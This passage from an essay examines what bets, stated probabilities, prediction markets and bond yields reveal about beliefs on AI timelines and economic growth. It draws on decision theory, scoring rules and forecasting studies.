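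A five-year average is a demanding test for a fast change. Growth of 20% a year makes output 2.5 times as large in five years. If output grew by 2.5% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by about 52% in each of the last two to reach that average. The team could therefore lose even if AI transformed the economy by 2030, because the average would include the slow years. The reader had also offered a version without this problem, which set a limit of 28% on growth in any single year. That limit was also one and a half times the record, which dates from 1942.

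Another kind of economic bet is on how AI companies will fare. A forum member who expected an AI crash within five years offered a one-year bet in which the other party would pay $25,000 if there was a crash and receive $3,125 if there wasn't. The member described the odds as 7:1 and the implied probability as 12.5%, but the stakes are 8:1, so the person betting on a crash breaks even at a probability of about 11% (3,125 / 28,125). At 7:1 odds, the smaller stake would have been $3,571.

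The author had noticed that even 12.5% was well above the forecasts on Metaculus, although the question there defined a crash more strictly. A commenter asked about crashes that were part of a wider recession, and the author was willing to count those. This was despite wanting to give the winnings to people who would campaign to restrict the weakened companies, which would be harder in a recession. The two also discussed whether to measure a crash by the companies' value or by investment in them, which can swing further.

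Neither measure tests whether AI will transform the economy. Internet companies lost most of their market value after 2000, but the internet kept spreading. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s could bet on a crash before then without contradicting herself, if she thinks investors have paid too much too soon.

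## What does taking or refusing a bet reveal about belief?

Someone who knows only that a person bet on an AI crash could easily misjudge her views about AI. Philosophers have still used bets to explain what a credence, or degree of belief, is. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that the established way to measure a person's belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds she will accept. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

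De Finetti's definition gives an exact number for a person's belief because she names the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and an opponent decides whether she buys or sells it. If she believes the event is 30% likely but names 50 cents, her opponent can sell her the ticket, and she loses 20 cents on average. If she names 10 cents, he can buy it from her, and she again loses 20 cents on average. She can be sure of avoiding an average loss only by naming 30 cents.

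In almost all bets on AI, the parties agree on one pair of stakes and each takes a side, which reveals only a lower limit on the probability each gives their own side. When MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, he showed at most that he gave fast growth more than a 20% chance, and he could have believed 25% or 90%. Brundage's bet is more informative because he needs to be about 91% sure to break even. People can also take a side they expect to lose, as Barnett did in the 2030 benchmark bet.

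Someone who accepts 4:1 odds on fast growth but refuses even odds seems to have a credence between 20% and 50%. The bet she accepted suggests the lower limit, and the one she refused suggests the upper limit. But she may have had other reasons for either decision.

Ramsey knew that bets measure belief inexactly, because money is worth less to people who have more of it, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and proposing a bet may change a person's opinion. *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, goes further by imagining a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no preferences, so no bet can attract him. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't simply be a willingness to bet, though a bet can still be evidence of a credence.

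### What else moves a bettor

Suppose a bettor risks s to win w, and everything else she gets from betting, such as fun or publicity, is worth g dollars to her whether she wins or loses. If her credence is p, she gains on average when

p > (s − g) / (s + w).

Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 in the 2030 benchmark bet, and said his goal was to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. If making the bet was worth $200 to him for that reason, win or lose, he needed a credence of 65% to break even, rather than 75%.

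For someone who finds betting a nuisance, g is negative and the threshold rises. Larger stakes reduce this effect, but fear of a serious loss then starts to raise the threshold too. Suppose a person has $20,000, values every doubling of her wealth equally, and loses $50 worth of time by arranging a bet. At even stakes, she needs a credence of 75% to bet $100, 54% to bet $1,000 and 63% to bet $10,000. Of the three, her decision on the $1,000 bet therefore best indicates whether her credence is above 50%.

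One critic of Caplan, commenting on a post at Econlib (2016), asked whether all his outstanding bets even added up to $1,000, which would be a pittance next to his salary. Others defended people who refuse to bet because they dislike risk. A commenter replied that someone too unsure to risk a tiny part of her own wealth shouldn't support policies that restrict other people's freedom. That argument has some force against a campaigner who claims to be nearly certain that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 10%, because she can consistently refuse an even bet on catastrophe and still think the risk justifies regulation.

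A hedged bet may reveal nothing about what the bettor believes. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economist Noah Smith describes two bets he made on US inflation, with pizza dinners as the stakes. He bet Brad DeLong that inflation would go over 5% by July 2015, at 50-to-1 odds in Smith's favor. He also bet Patrick Chovanec that it would not, giving Chovanec 25-to-1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and lose 25. If it didn't, he would win one, lose one and break even.

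Someone who knew only about the bet with DeLong would conclude that Smith gave high inflation a probability above about 2%, and from the other bet alone they would conclude it was below about 4%. He couldn't lose overall, so the two bets together were a good deal for him whatever probability he gave. He said he had made the first bet largely to publicize how low inflation was, and the second so that he could write about it.

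Smith agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Tabarrok replied at Marginal Revolution that Smith's case was unusual. Most bets create an asset that nobody can buy elsewhere, so they are hard to cancel out. He once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and no market offered the opposite side.

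Tabarrok is probably right that few people have fully offset their bets on AI. But a bettor may well have something that partly offsets one, such as shares in AI companies or a job that AI threatens. She may even bet against what she expects. In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a reader recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. If they didn't exist, he would have wasted years of work, but winning the bet would be some consolation. An AI safety researcher could bet on long timelines for the same reason.

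In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan argues that ordinary people don't reason like this and instead consider each decision separately. Someone may hardly think about inflation when choosing a pension fund but certainly does when betting on it. He adds that nobody can tell from a stranger's investments what she believes, even about finance. This is in tension with his complaint that AI pessimists don't borrow heavily, where he infers their beliefs from how they manage their money.

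Cowen answered that compartmentalized thinking also makes small bets less revealing. People who don't bother to make small improvements to their investments won't much mind a small bet at poor odds either, and they can make one to show loyalty, as they might cheer for a sports team. He would look instead at whom a person married, what she spends and how she uses her time. By this reasoning, a change of career is better evidence of someone's beliefs about AI than a $500 bet, though it is also a poor guide to the exact probability they assign.

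### When few people accept

The small number of takers for the 2022 benchmark bet made one reader doubt that people with short timelines meant what they said. That inference needs four premises:

1. The people in question saw the offer while it was open.
2. The terms were good for them, given what they said they believed.
3. They could use the money if they won.
4. Betting cost them nothing except the risk of losing the stake.

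Many people saw the 2022 offer, which drew about 120 comments on LessWrong. It soon closed because of its $1,000 limit, but that only partly explains why more people didn't bet, because another forum member offered to take the same side for almost any amount and at much better odds. That person was willing to use a middleman, but anyone interested had to contact them through a chat service and decide whether to trust a stranger.

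The larger problem was the terms, because someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance without giving two benchmark milestones a 75% chance. Alexander similarly turned down deBoer's terms because he expected the disruption to come later, and he named a date for which he would bet.

One reader pointed out that the bet needed to offer much better odds for a lack of takers to count against short timelines, since people with short timelines expect future money to be worth little to them. Another complained that the bet locked up money for eight years to earn 33%. Nobody had to lock up any money in this case, but people with short timelines could still expect the winnings to be of little use. The sum can also be too small to matter. If Musk had $200 billion when Marcus challenged him to a $500,000 bet, the stake was as significant to him as 50 cents is to someone with $200,000, so his silence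 is almost no evidence about his timelines.

A person may refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to how confident they are. Sumner explained at Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet. He hates aggravation, feels bad when he takes money from a friend, and can't be sure that a stranger will pay. He would want to consult his wife about a large bet. He also thought that if he won a public bet against someone famous, hostile readers would bombard him with more challenges and taunt him when he refused.

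Sumner's own forecasts show how much expected profit a person may pass up for such reasons. Before the 2024 US election, he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. As he recalls, betting markets had Trump at 60% to 65% for the election and 25% to 30% for the popular vote. At the midpoints of those ranges, he should have expected to make 20% on a bet on the election and about 80% on the popular vote. He didn't bet because a small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account. Trump won both, so Sumner wasn't avoiding bets he would have lost.

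Caplan draws a much stronger conclusion in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, writing that refusing all bets shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking about." Eli Dourado defends a weaker version in *Some points on betting*. He grants that people's careers already depend on their beliefs, so betting on those beliefs adds to their risk. But he thinks the expected winnings should often outweigh the added risk, so observers can still learn something from a refusal.

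How much a refusal reveals depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose sincere people turn down 90% of the bets that their stated beliefs should make attractive, and insincere people turn down 99%. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is insincere, one refusal should raise that to only about 52%. A large group is potentially more revealing. If 1,000 people who stated the belief saw an offer that stayed open, and all of them were sincere, about 100 should accept. Only two acceptances would be very surprising, and would suggest either that few of the people were sincere or that sincere people accept far less often than 10% of the time.

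Colbourn found only one taker in nearly a year of offering to bet on doom, which suggests that sincere people often don't take bets that match their beliefs. Few people would conclude that the skeptics secretly expected to die. They may not have seen the offer, may not have trusted Colbourn to pay, or may not have wanted the hassle. People with short timelines can have the same reasons for not taking a bet, and they also have to worry about whether the money will be any use to them.

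### Why an offer is evidence

Someone who accepts all four premises can still sensibly refuse a bet, because the offer itself may change her credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether a person accepts depends on the credence she would have when offered the bet, which may differ from her current one.

Suppose a woman honestly says there is a 60% chance that AI will pass a certain test by 2028. A stranger then offers to bet her at even odds that it won't. He wrote the terms, and she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he knows something important, such as that the only laboratory able to run the test has canceled it. If he does, she would put the chance of a pass at 10%; otherwise she would keep it at 60%. Her credence after the offer is therefore 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10%, or about 43%, so she refuses the bet even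 though she was honest when she said 60%.

LessWrong's rule is that a person should accept a profitable bet or change her beliefs. A person who refuses a bet on an event may now think the event is more likely than she did before the offer. Imagine that a pot of gold lies behind one of a million doors. A host who knows where it is selects that door and two others, picks one of the three at random, and offers the player an even bet that the gold is behind it. She should refuse, because she would lose two times out of three, even though her credence that the gold is there has risen from one in a million to one in three.

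Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, warns that a person who changes her mind too little when offered a bet will lose money to better-informed people. But if she adopts the odds of anyone who offers her a five-cent bet, people can easily fool her, even though they can't take much of her money. A commenter added that bookmakers worry constantly about informed bettors.

Anyone Caplan offers a bet has particular reason to be careful. Sumner wrote that Caplan had made several dozen bets and won almost all of them, many against people with foolish positions. According to Econlib (2013), Caplan explained the scarcity of bets by saying that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth." But his record could also make people who are right reluctant to bet, because an offer from someone who wins 95% of his even-odds bets should worry anyone whose own evidence isn't very strong.

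But the person who writes the terms doesn't always know more. Barnett and Besiroglu chose seven milestones without studying them closely, and a reader who assumed otherwise would have missed a good bet.

### Why rational people might never bet

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that under certain conditions this caution rules out betting completely. Suppose people dislike risk and have already made every trade that benefits all of them, given their beliefs at the time. Each then receives some private information. If they agree on how to interpret such information, and it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is acceptable to everyone, none of them will strictly prefer that trade to no trade. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

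Nobody needs the new bet as insurance, so each person would want it only if she thought she had the better side. The other party's willingness to accept is evidence that she doesn't. Milgrom and Stokey say a colleague named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

They illustrate it with two bettors, here called Ann and Ben. Ann bets $1 that an event will happen, and Ben bets $1 that it won't. The evidence about the event can be in any of five states, and neither bettor can always tell exactly which state it is in.

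| State | Chance of this state | Chance of the event | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

Suppose the state is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the event is two-thirds likely. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the event is one-third likely. If they reason no further, both are keen to bet.

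If they do think further, they should start with the states in which one of them would certainly refuse. Ben refuses in state 1, because he knows the event is 80% likely. So when Ann knows that the state is 1 or 2, she should refuse, because Ben will accept only in state 2, where the odds are against her. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he knows that the state is 4 or 5, because Ann would accept only in state 4. In the case they actually face, Ann can now work out that Ben will accept only if the state is 3. The event is then 50% likely, so she expects to gain nothing and will refuse if she dislikes risk even slightly.

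People bet anyway, partly because few of them reason this far or trust others to. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, showed that even very small doubts about other traders' rationality can allow arbitrarily large volumes of trade. People may also bet to learn how good they are at it. In *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade*, newcomers are unsure of their skill and face better traders, but still find trading worthwhile because they will be in the market for more than one period.

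People are also more willing to trade when some of their opponents want insurance or need cash, because they no longer have to assume that everyone who wants to trade knows more than they do. In a numerical example by the economist Eric Rasmusen, trade happens in 55 of every 100 cases, and superior information is the direct motive in 45 of them. The less informed party keeps trading because of the other ten. Manheim's wish to hedge against a recession could have reassured Grilo in this way.

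The theorem also doesn't cover some bets on transformative AI. It assumes that people have already traded on their original differences of opinion, and Moll and MacAskill had no market where they could do that for US growth up to 2033. They also seem to disagree mainly about what public evidence means, and neither needs to suspect the other of having secret information. Two people with different starting beliefs can therefore make a first bet without violating the theorem.

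The idea that honest and rational people should never agree to disagree poses a harder challenge. Abram Demski's *Kelly Bet or Update?* contrasts it with the view that probability is willingness to bet. If Moll and MacAskill each consider the other as informed and sensible as himself, each should adjust his opinion in light of the other's. By betting anyway, each shows both a credence about growth and some confidence in his own judgment over the other's.

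### A bet in place of an argument

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, thinks people should bet for the same reason they argue, which is to persuade. Other things being equal, people are willing to bet more when they hold a belief more strongly, so it is reasonable to treat their bets as evidence. His readers objected that this lets people buy persuasiveness. If Helm-Burger had privately thought his chance was only 50%, his bet would have cost him $500 on average. Most people would mind losing that much, but a company could treat it as cheap advertising.

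Even a sincere bet shows only that the bettor is confident. One of Hanson's readers imagined two engineers, one who draws a circuit and bets that it works, and one who supplies an analysis. The first engineer's confidence is informative without a bet if she is famous for rarely making mistakes, and if nobody knows her record, the bet doesn't show that her confidence is justified. Hanson's side can fairly answer that someone who learns that a famous investor has bought shares in a company has reason to think better of it, even without knowing why he bought them. So a bet adds most when listeners respect a person's judgment but doubt that she means what she says.

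On this view, it is reasonable to complain that readers would treat Barnett and Besiroglu's offer as an argument, since neither had a long record that could make his confidence persuasive by itself. One critic added that, regardless of who is right, people with long timelines can offer bets calmly and look virtuous, while people who expect a disaster look desperate and have little use for the winnings.

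Barnett's reply, that requiring arguments would discourage bets, is also reasonable if the argument has to be a full essay. But he and Besiroglu could have written a sentence about why they thought each milestone was hard, which would have taken little effort. For the MATH benchmark, that might have led Barnett to read the problems before he bet rather than two months later, and might have saved them $1,000.

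Requiring bets could discourage arguments too. Cowen feared that it would become a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan answered that it would tax people who think out loud and then won't back down after constructive criticism. Dourado worries that people would repeat conventional views to avoid being challenged to bet. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about even odds, which penalize anyone who develops an idea that is probably wrong but would be valuable if true. Even odds are less of a problem in bets on AI, where bettors usually negotiate the odds. Someone who gives explosive growth a 25% chance could have joined MacAskill's side at 4:1.

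Sumner's objection is harder to answer by offering better odds. He doesn't think he is good at predicting big swings in the economy, but he believes he knows how to prevent them. An AI safety researcher might similarly know how to make a system safer without having any idea when AGI will arrive, so a bet on timelines would test something she doesn't claim to know.

The loser of a bet may also decide that it tested the wrong thing. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) describes how Cowen lost a bet on US unemployment but said he felt he had won, because the share of people with jobs had barely changed even though the unemployment rate had fallen. It also describes how the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet to the economist Julian Simon over the price of five metals between 1980 and 1990. Ehrlich dismissed the result as meaningless, and he might have won with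 a different starting year.

A stated probability with reasons avoids some of these problems. It gives a number rather than an upper or lower bound, and listeners can check the reasons even if they distrust the speaker. Christiano gave 8% for an olympiad gold and explained his thinking. He also said how far a gold would move his forecast for transformative AI, which an ordinary bet on the olympiad could not have conveyed. A speaker can also give probabilities for events that would leave no winner alive to collect, or that are too unlikely for anyone to bother betting on. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, but his bet with Colbourn would also have suited someone who put it at 30% by the end of 2027 and trusted Colbourn to pay.

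Announcing a probability takes little effort, and a speaker who doesn't believe her own number may lose only some credibility years later. Giving reasons takes longer and exposes her to immediate criticism, but a clever person can find reasons for a number she doesn't believe. If she bets and is wrong, she loses money. A listener who already trusts her honesty therefore learns more from the number and the reasons than from a bet, while one who suspects her of exaggerating should ask which bets she would accept and at what odds.

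## Do bets forecast better than stated probabilities?

Listeners can also grade a stated probability once they know what happened. A common method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens (0.7²) and 0.09 if it doesn't (0.3²). A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

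If she really believes 30%, she can expect to score 0.21 by saying so (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). Saying 50% would give her 0.25, and saying 0% would give her an average of 0.30. In general, if her credence is p and she reports q, her average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believes 30% would average 0.42 by reporting 30% and a better 0.30 by reporting 0%, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

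The Brier score works like a long series of small bets, such as 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the event happens and are priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. The forecaster has to buy every ticket that costs no more than the probability she reports. If she believes 30% but reports 50%, she also buys the tickets priced from 31 to 50 cents, and she expects to lose a total of $2.10 on them. If she reports 10%, she misses the tickets priced from 11 to 29 cents, on which she expected to earn a total of $1.90. An ordinary bet is one of these tickets, such as the one MacAskill bought at 20 cents. He needed an opponent willing to sell it, but anyone can score a forecaster, even if everybody agrees with her.

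A proper scoring rule rewards honesty much more than effort. Reporting 35% instead of 30% worsens a forecaster's average score by only 0.0025, so she has little reason to spend a day finding out which is right. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a 2021 complaint about Metaculus, whose points system let people gain points on some questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who entered a thousand careless forecasts could collect more points than someone who researched one question for an hour. On a real-money exchange, the careless forecaster would have lost money. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site wanted to encourage many forecasts, and that people who only wanted points would do best to copy the existing average, which doesn't make it less accurate.

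### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared bets with stated probabilities on the same questions. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Traders competed on earnings, while poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

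Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the team forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the averages for being too cautious or too bold. This advantage was greatest early in questions that took a long time to resolve.

The traders weren't risking their own money, so the study compares two ways of combining opinions but doesn't show whether real stakes make people more accurate. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared a real-money and a play-money exchange on the same 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. But sports fans may try hard without money, and there is less reason to expect many people to research a dull economic question for nothing.

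In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Jason Dana and colleagues had traders state a probability before every trade, so that both sets of forecasts came from the same people. A weighted combination of the stated probabilities was at least as accurate as the market's prices. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders knew something that the prices did not reflect. This is plausible, because a trade shows only whether the trader's probability is above or below the price.

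*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov and others, 2024) found that markets and team polls were statistically tied in accuracy. Under both methods, small groups of forecasters with excellent records beat large crowds. In these tournaments, the choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more than whether they traded or stated probabilities.

These results carry over to AI only in part. Most of the tournament questions resolved within months, so the researchers could find out who forecast well and how far to adjust the average. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. The adjustment is also risky for AI. If ten people each have different evidence and all say 70%, their combined evidence may justify 90%. But if all ten have read the same benchmark results, 70% may already be right.

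Some AI questions have now resolved, including the olympiad gold, for which we have several forecasts from 2022. In a tournament run that year by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a gold medal by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on questions like those above) gave it 2.3%. AI then won gold, so the Brier scores are 0.71 for Yudkowsky (16%), 0.84 for the experts, 0.85 for Christiano (8%) and 0.95 for the superforecasters. All of these are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

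One surprising event suggests that success at forecasting elections and wars doesn't guarantee success with AI. It can't show which method is better, since events that a good forecaster gives an 8% chance should sometimes happen. A fair comparison would put the same few dozen AI questions to traders, experts and superforecasters on the same day.

### What the current AGI forecasts measure

Real-money exchanges have so far added little to this subject. Astral Codex Ten reported in early 2026 that sports made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Alexander suggested that the exchanges lacked questions whose answers would resolve important disagreements, such as whether scaling up current AI systems will lead to AGI. Such questions take a long time to settle and are hard to judge, and an exchange can earn more from sports.

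Forecasting sites and surveys do offer dates. Metaculus has two well-known questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about the first general AI system. The second requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In a 2025 discussion for Epoch AI, Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil, who expected slower progress, gave their median dates for several milestones.

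| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes an easier Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Barnett, 2025 | AI is capable enough to make 30% yearly growth possible | 2035 to 2040, perhaps sooner |
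| Barnett, 2025 | The economy actually grows by 30% in a year | About 2045, perhaps later |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI can do any job that a person could do remotely | About 2055 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The 15-year gap in this table is weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic about AI than AI researchers are. The researchers answered almost three years earlier, and most of the gap could come from the questions' different definitions. The wording of a question can move a group's median by much more than 15 years. The researchers' own medians for when AI will be able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although being able to do every task seems to imply being able to do every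 occupation.

Barnett's answers show how one person can give several dates and still be consistent. He was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap human-level AI would lead to growth above 30% a year. Taking the midpoint of 75%, he should see at most a 37.5% chance of such growth by the date he gives the AI a 50% chance of arriving. His chance for the growth reaches 50% only when his chance for the AI reaches 67% (0.5 / 0.75), which may be many years later.

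A median date also differs from a market price. Someone whose median is 2032 might give AGI by 2030 a 45% chance or a 20% chance, depending on how spread out her forecast is. A bettor offered even odds on AGI by 2030 needs that probability, which she can't get from the median alone.

Two 2025 forecasts of Kurzweil's Turing test bet were 25 points apart. New models came out between the two forecasts, so the gap doesn't show which group was right.

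### Interest rates as a bet on AI

Investors make a far larger bet on the future when they lend money for 30 years. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. They started from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they may die. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If σ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value she gets from an extra dollar.

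People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and none if they expect to be dead, unless they care about what happens to the money afterwards. Either expectation makes lenders scarce, so the prospect of either a good or a bad outcome from AI should raise real interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom might raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

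Chow and his coauthors then estimated the real interest rate that a particular set of timelines would imply. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. They assumed that, if it came, it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. In their model, the 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible.

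A simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. Under those probabilities, there is about a 37% chance that transformative AI does not arrive within 30 years (0.98⁸ × 0.97⁶ × 0.96¹⁶). A lender who thought money would be useless after it arrived would need an extra 3.4 percentage points of interest a year to compensate for the 63% chance that it does arrive. The full model adds 3.1 points. In the full model, money is still worth a little to the lender after a boom. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume almost 14 times as much, and a dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. This is why changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

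A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 adds 6.5 points to the 30-year real interest rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 adds 13. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his coauthors concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely, and that anyone who disagreed could bet against government bonds. They estimated that if real rates rose by three points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value. They multiplied the rise by 20, the fund's sensitivity to rates, which overstates the loss when rates change this much. A 20-year bond that makes a single payment would lose about 44%.

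Unlike a private bet, such a trade needs no named opponent, judge or definition of AGI. The bettor can collect as soon as other investors change their minds, unless AI kills everyone first.

### Objections to reading AI from interest rates

The argument assumes that higher growth makes people value future money less. In 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth only meant more of today's goods, a rich person would soon have enough of them. But AI might also produce new goods that people would save for years to buy, such as a treatment that adds decades to their lives. Saving would then rise, and interest rates could fall.

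Risk also weakens the link between expected growth and interest rates. Wachter and Wachter use AI companies' spending and industry forecasts to estimate that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial uncertainty. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, interest rates would be five percentage points higher with 7% growth than with 2%. In their model, the rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point, because uncertainty about future growth gives people a reason to save more. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises by about three points.

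Even one economist can reach opposite conclusions about interest rates by changing the model. Blockworks describes two papers by Caleb Maresca, who also ran the simulated prediction markets discussed earlier. In the first, people expect AI to replace most labor and compete to own a share of AI's future income, which drives interest rates up. In the second, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

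*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) supports its argument with data from 89 countries. It compares interest rates with professional forecasts of inflation and growth, and finds that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. It finds the same relationship using inflation-linked bonds. But the data include no country where 30% growth or extinction was expected. For the effect of extinction risk, the paper has to rely on studies of individuals, such as one finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

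Prices also can't reflect possibilities that investors haven't considered, and probably few bond traders had thought about explosive growth in early 2023. This objection is weaker now. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated the effect of AI on interest rates, and they cite the argument by Chow and his coauthors.

Real rates have risen since then. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973% on August 20, 2026, the highest in almost 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). That is about 1.4 points higher than at the end of 2022. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, so investors coming to see the chance as a little more than 20% could explain the whole rise.

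Expectations of transformative AI probably don't explain the rise in rates. TipsWatch attributes this year's increase mostly to an inflation shock. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March when the rate was 2.75%, Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy. He added that technology companies were probably already raising rates by borrowing so much to build data centers, which could happen even if AI never proves transformative. Someone who bet against these bonds at the end of 2022 may well have made money, but mostly for reasons unrelated to her AI timelines.

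Halperin still thinks interest rates are far too low for investors to be confident of 30% growth within 20 or 30 years, but he concedes that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that investors already agree with the shortest timelines. It is of little use for judging a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043, because that chance adds only half a point to the rate in the model, which is less than the error that the other objections introduce.

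### Bond prices when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on too many things, so later studies look at how rates change when news about AI comes out. In the 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US bond yields moved in the weeks around each date, then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

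Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad by checking whether the Metaculus date for general AI had moved. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17 where it moved earlier. After adjusting for the many bonds they tested, they found that random dates would produce a result this strong about 0.7% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side, and about 4% of the time with a window of 30.

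The 2023 argument seems to predict the opposite, since faster progress should raise rates. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. The second figure is hard to believe as the whole explanation. If the changes added up over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by about three points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least about 3%.

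Howard Kung, James Paron and a coauthor offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth rises, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points. In an earlier version of the study, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the releases. By the same ratio, only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release would produce that fall. If this explanation is right, investors became slightly more optimistic about AI.

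The result also depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirmed that yields fell around releases of closed models, but found that they rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open model, which anyone can download. The total effect across both kinds was hard to distinguish from zero.

Bond investors seem to react to AI news, although 30 releases, often within weeks of each other, are a small sample. But economists disagree about whether a falling yield means investors expect more growth or less. A private bet on GDP is much smaller and takes longer to settle, but both sides agree on what they are betting on.

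### Where each method is useful

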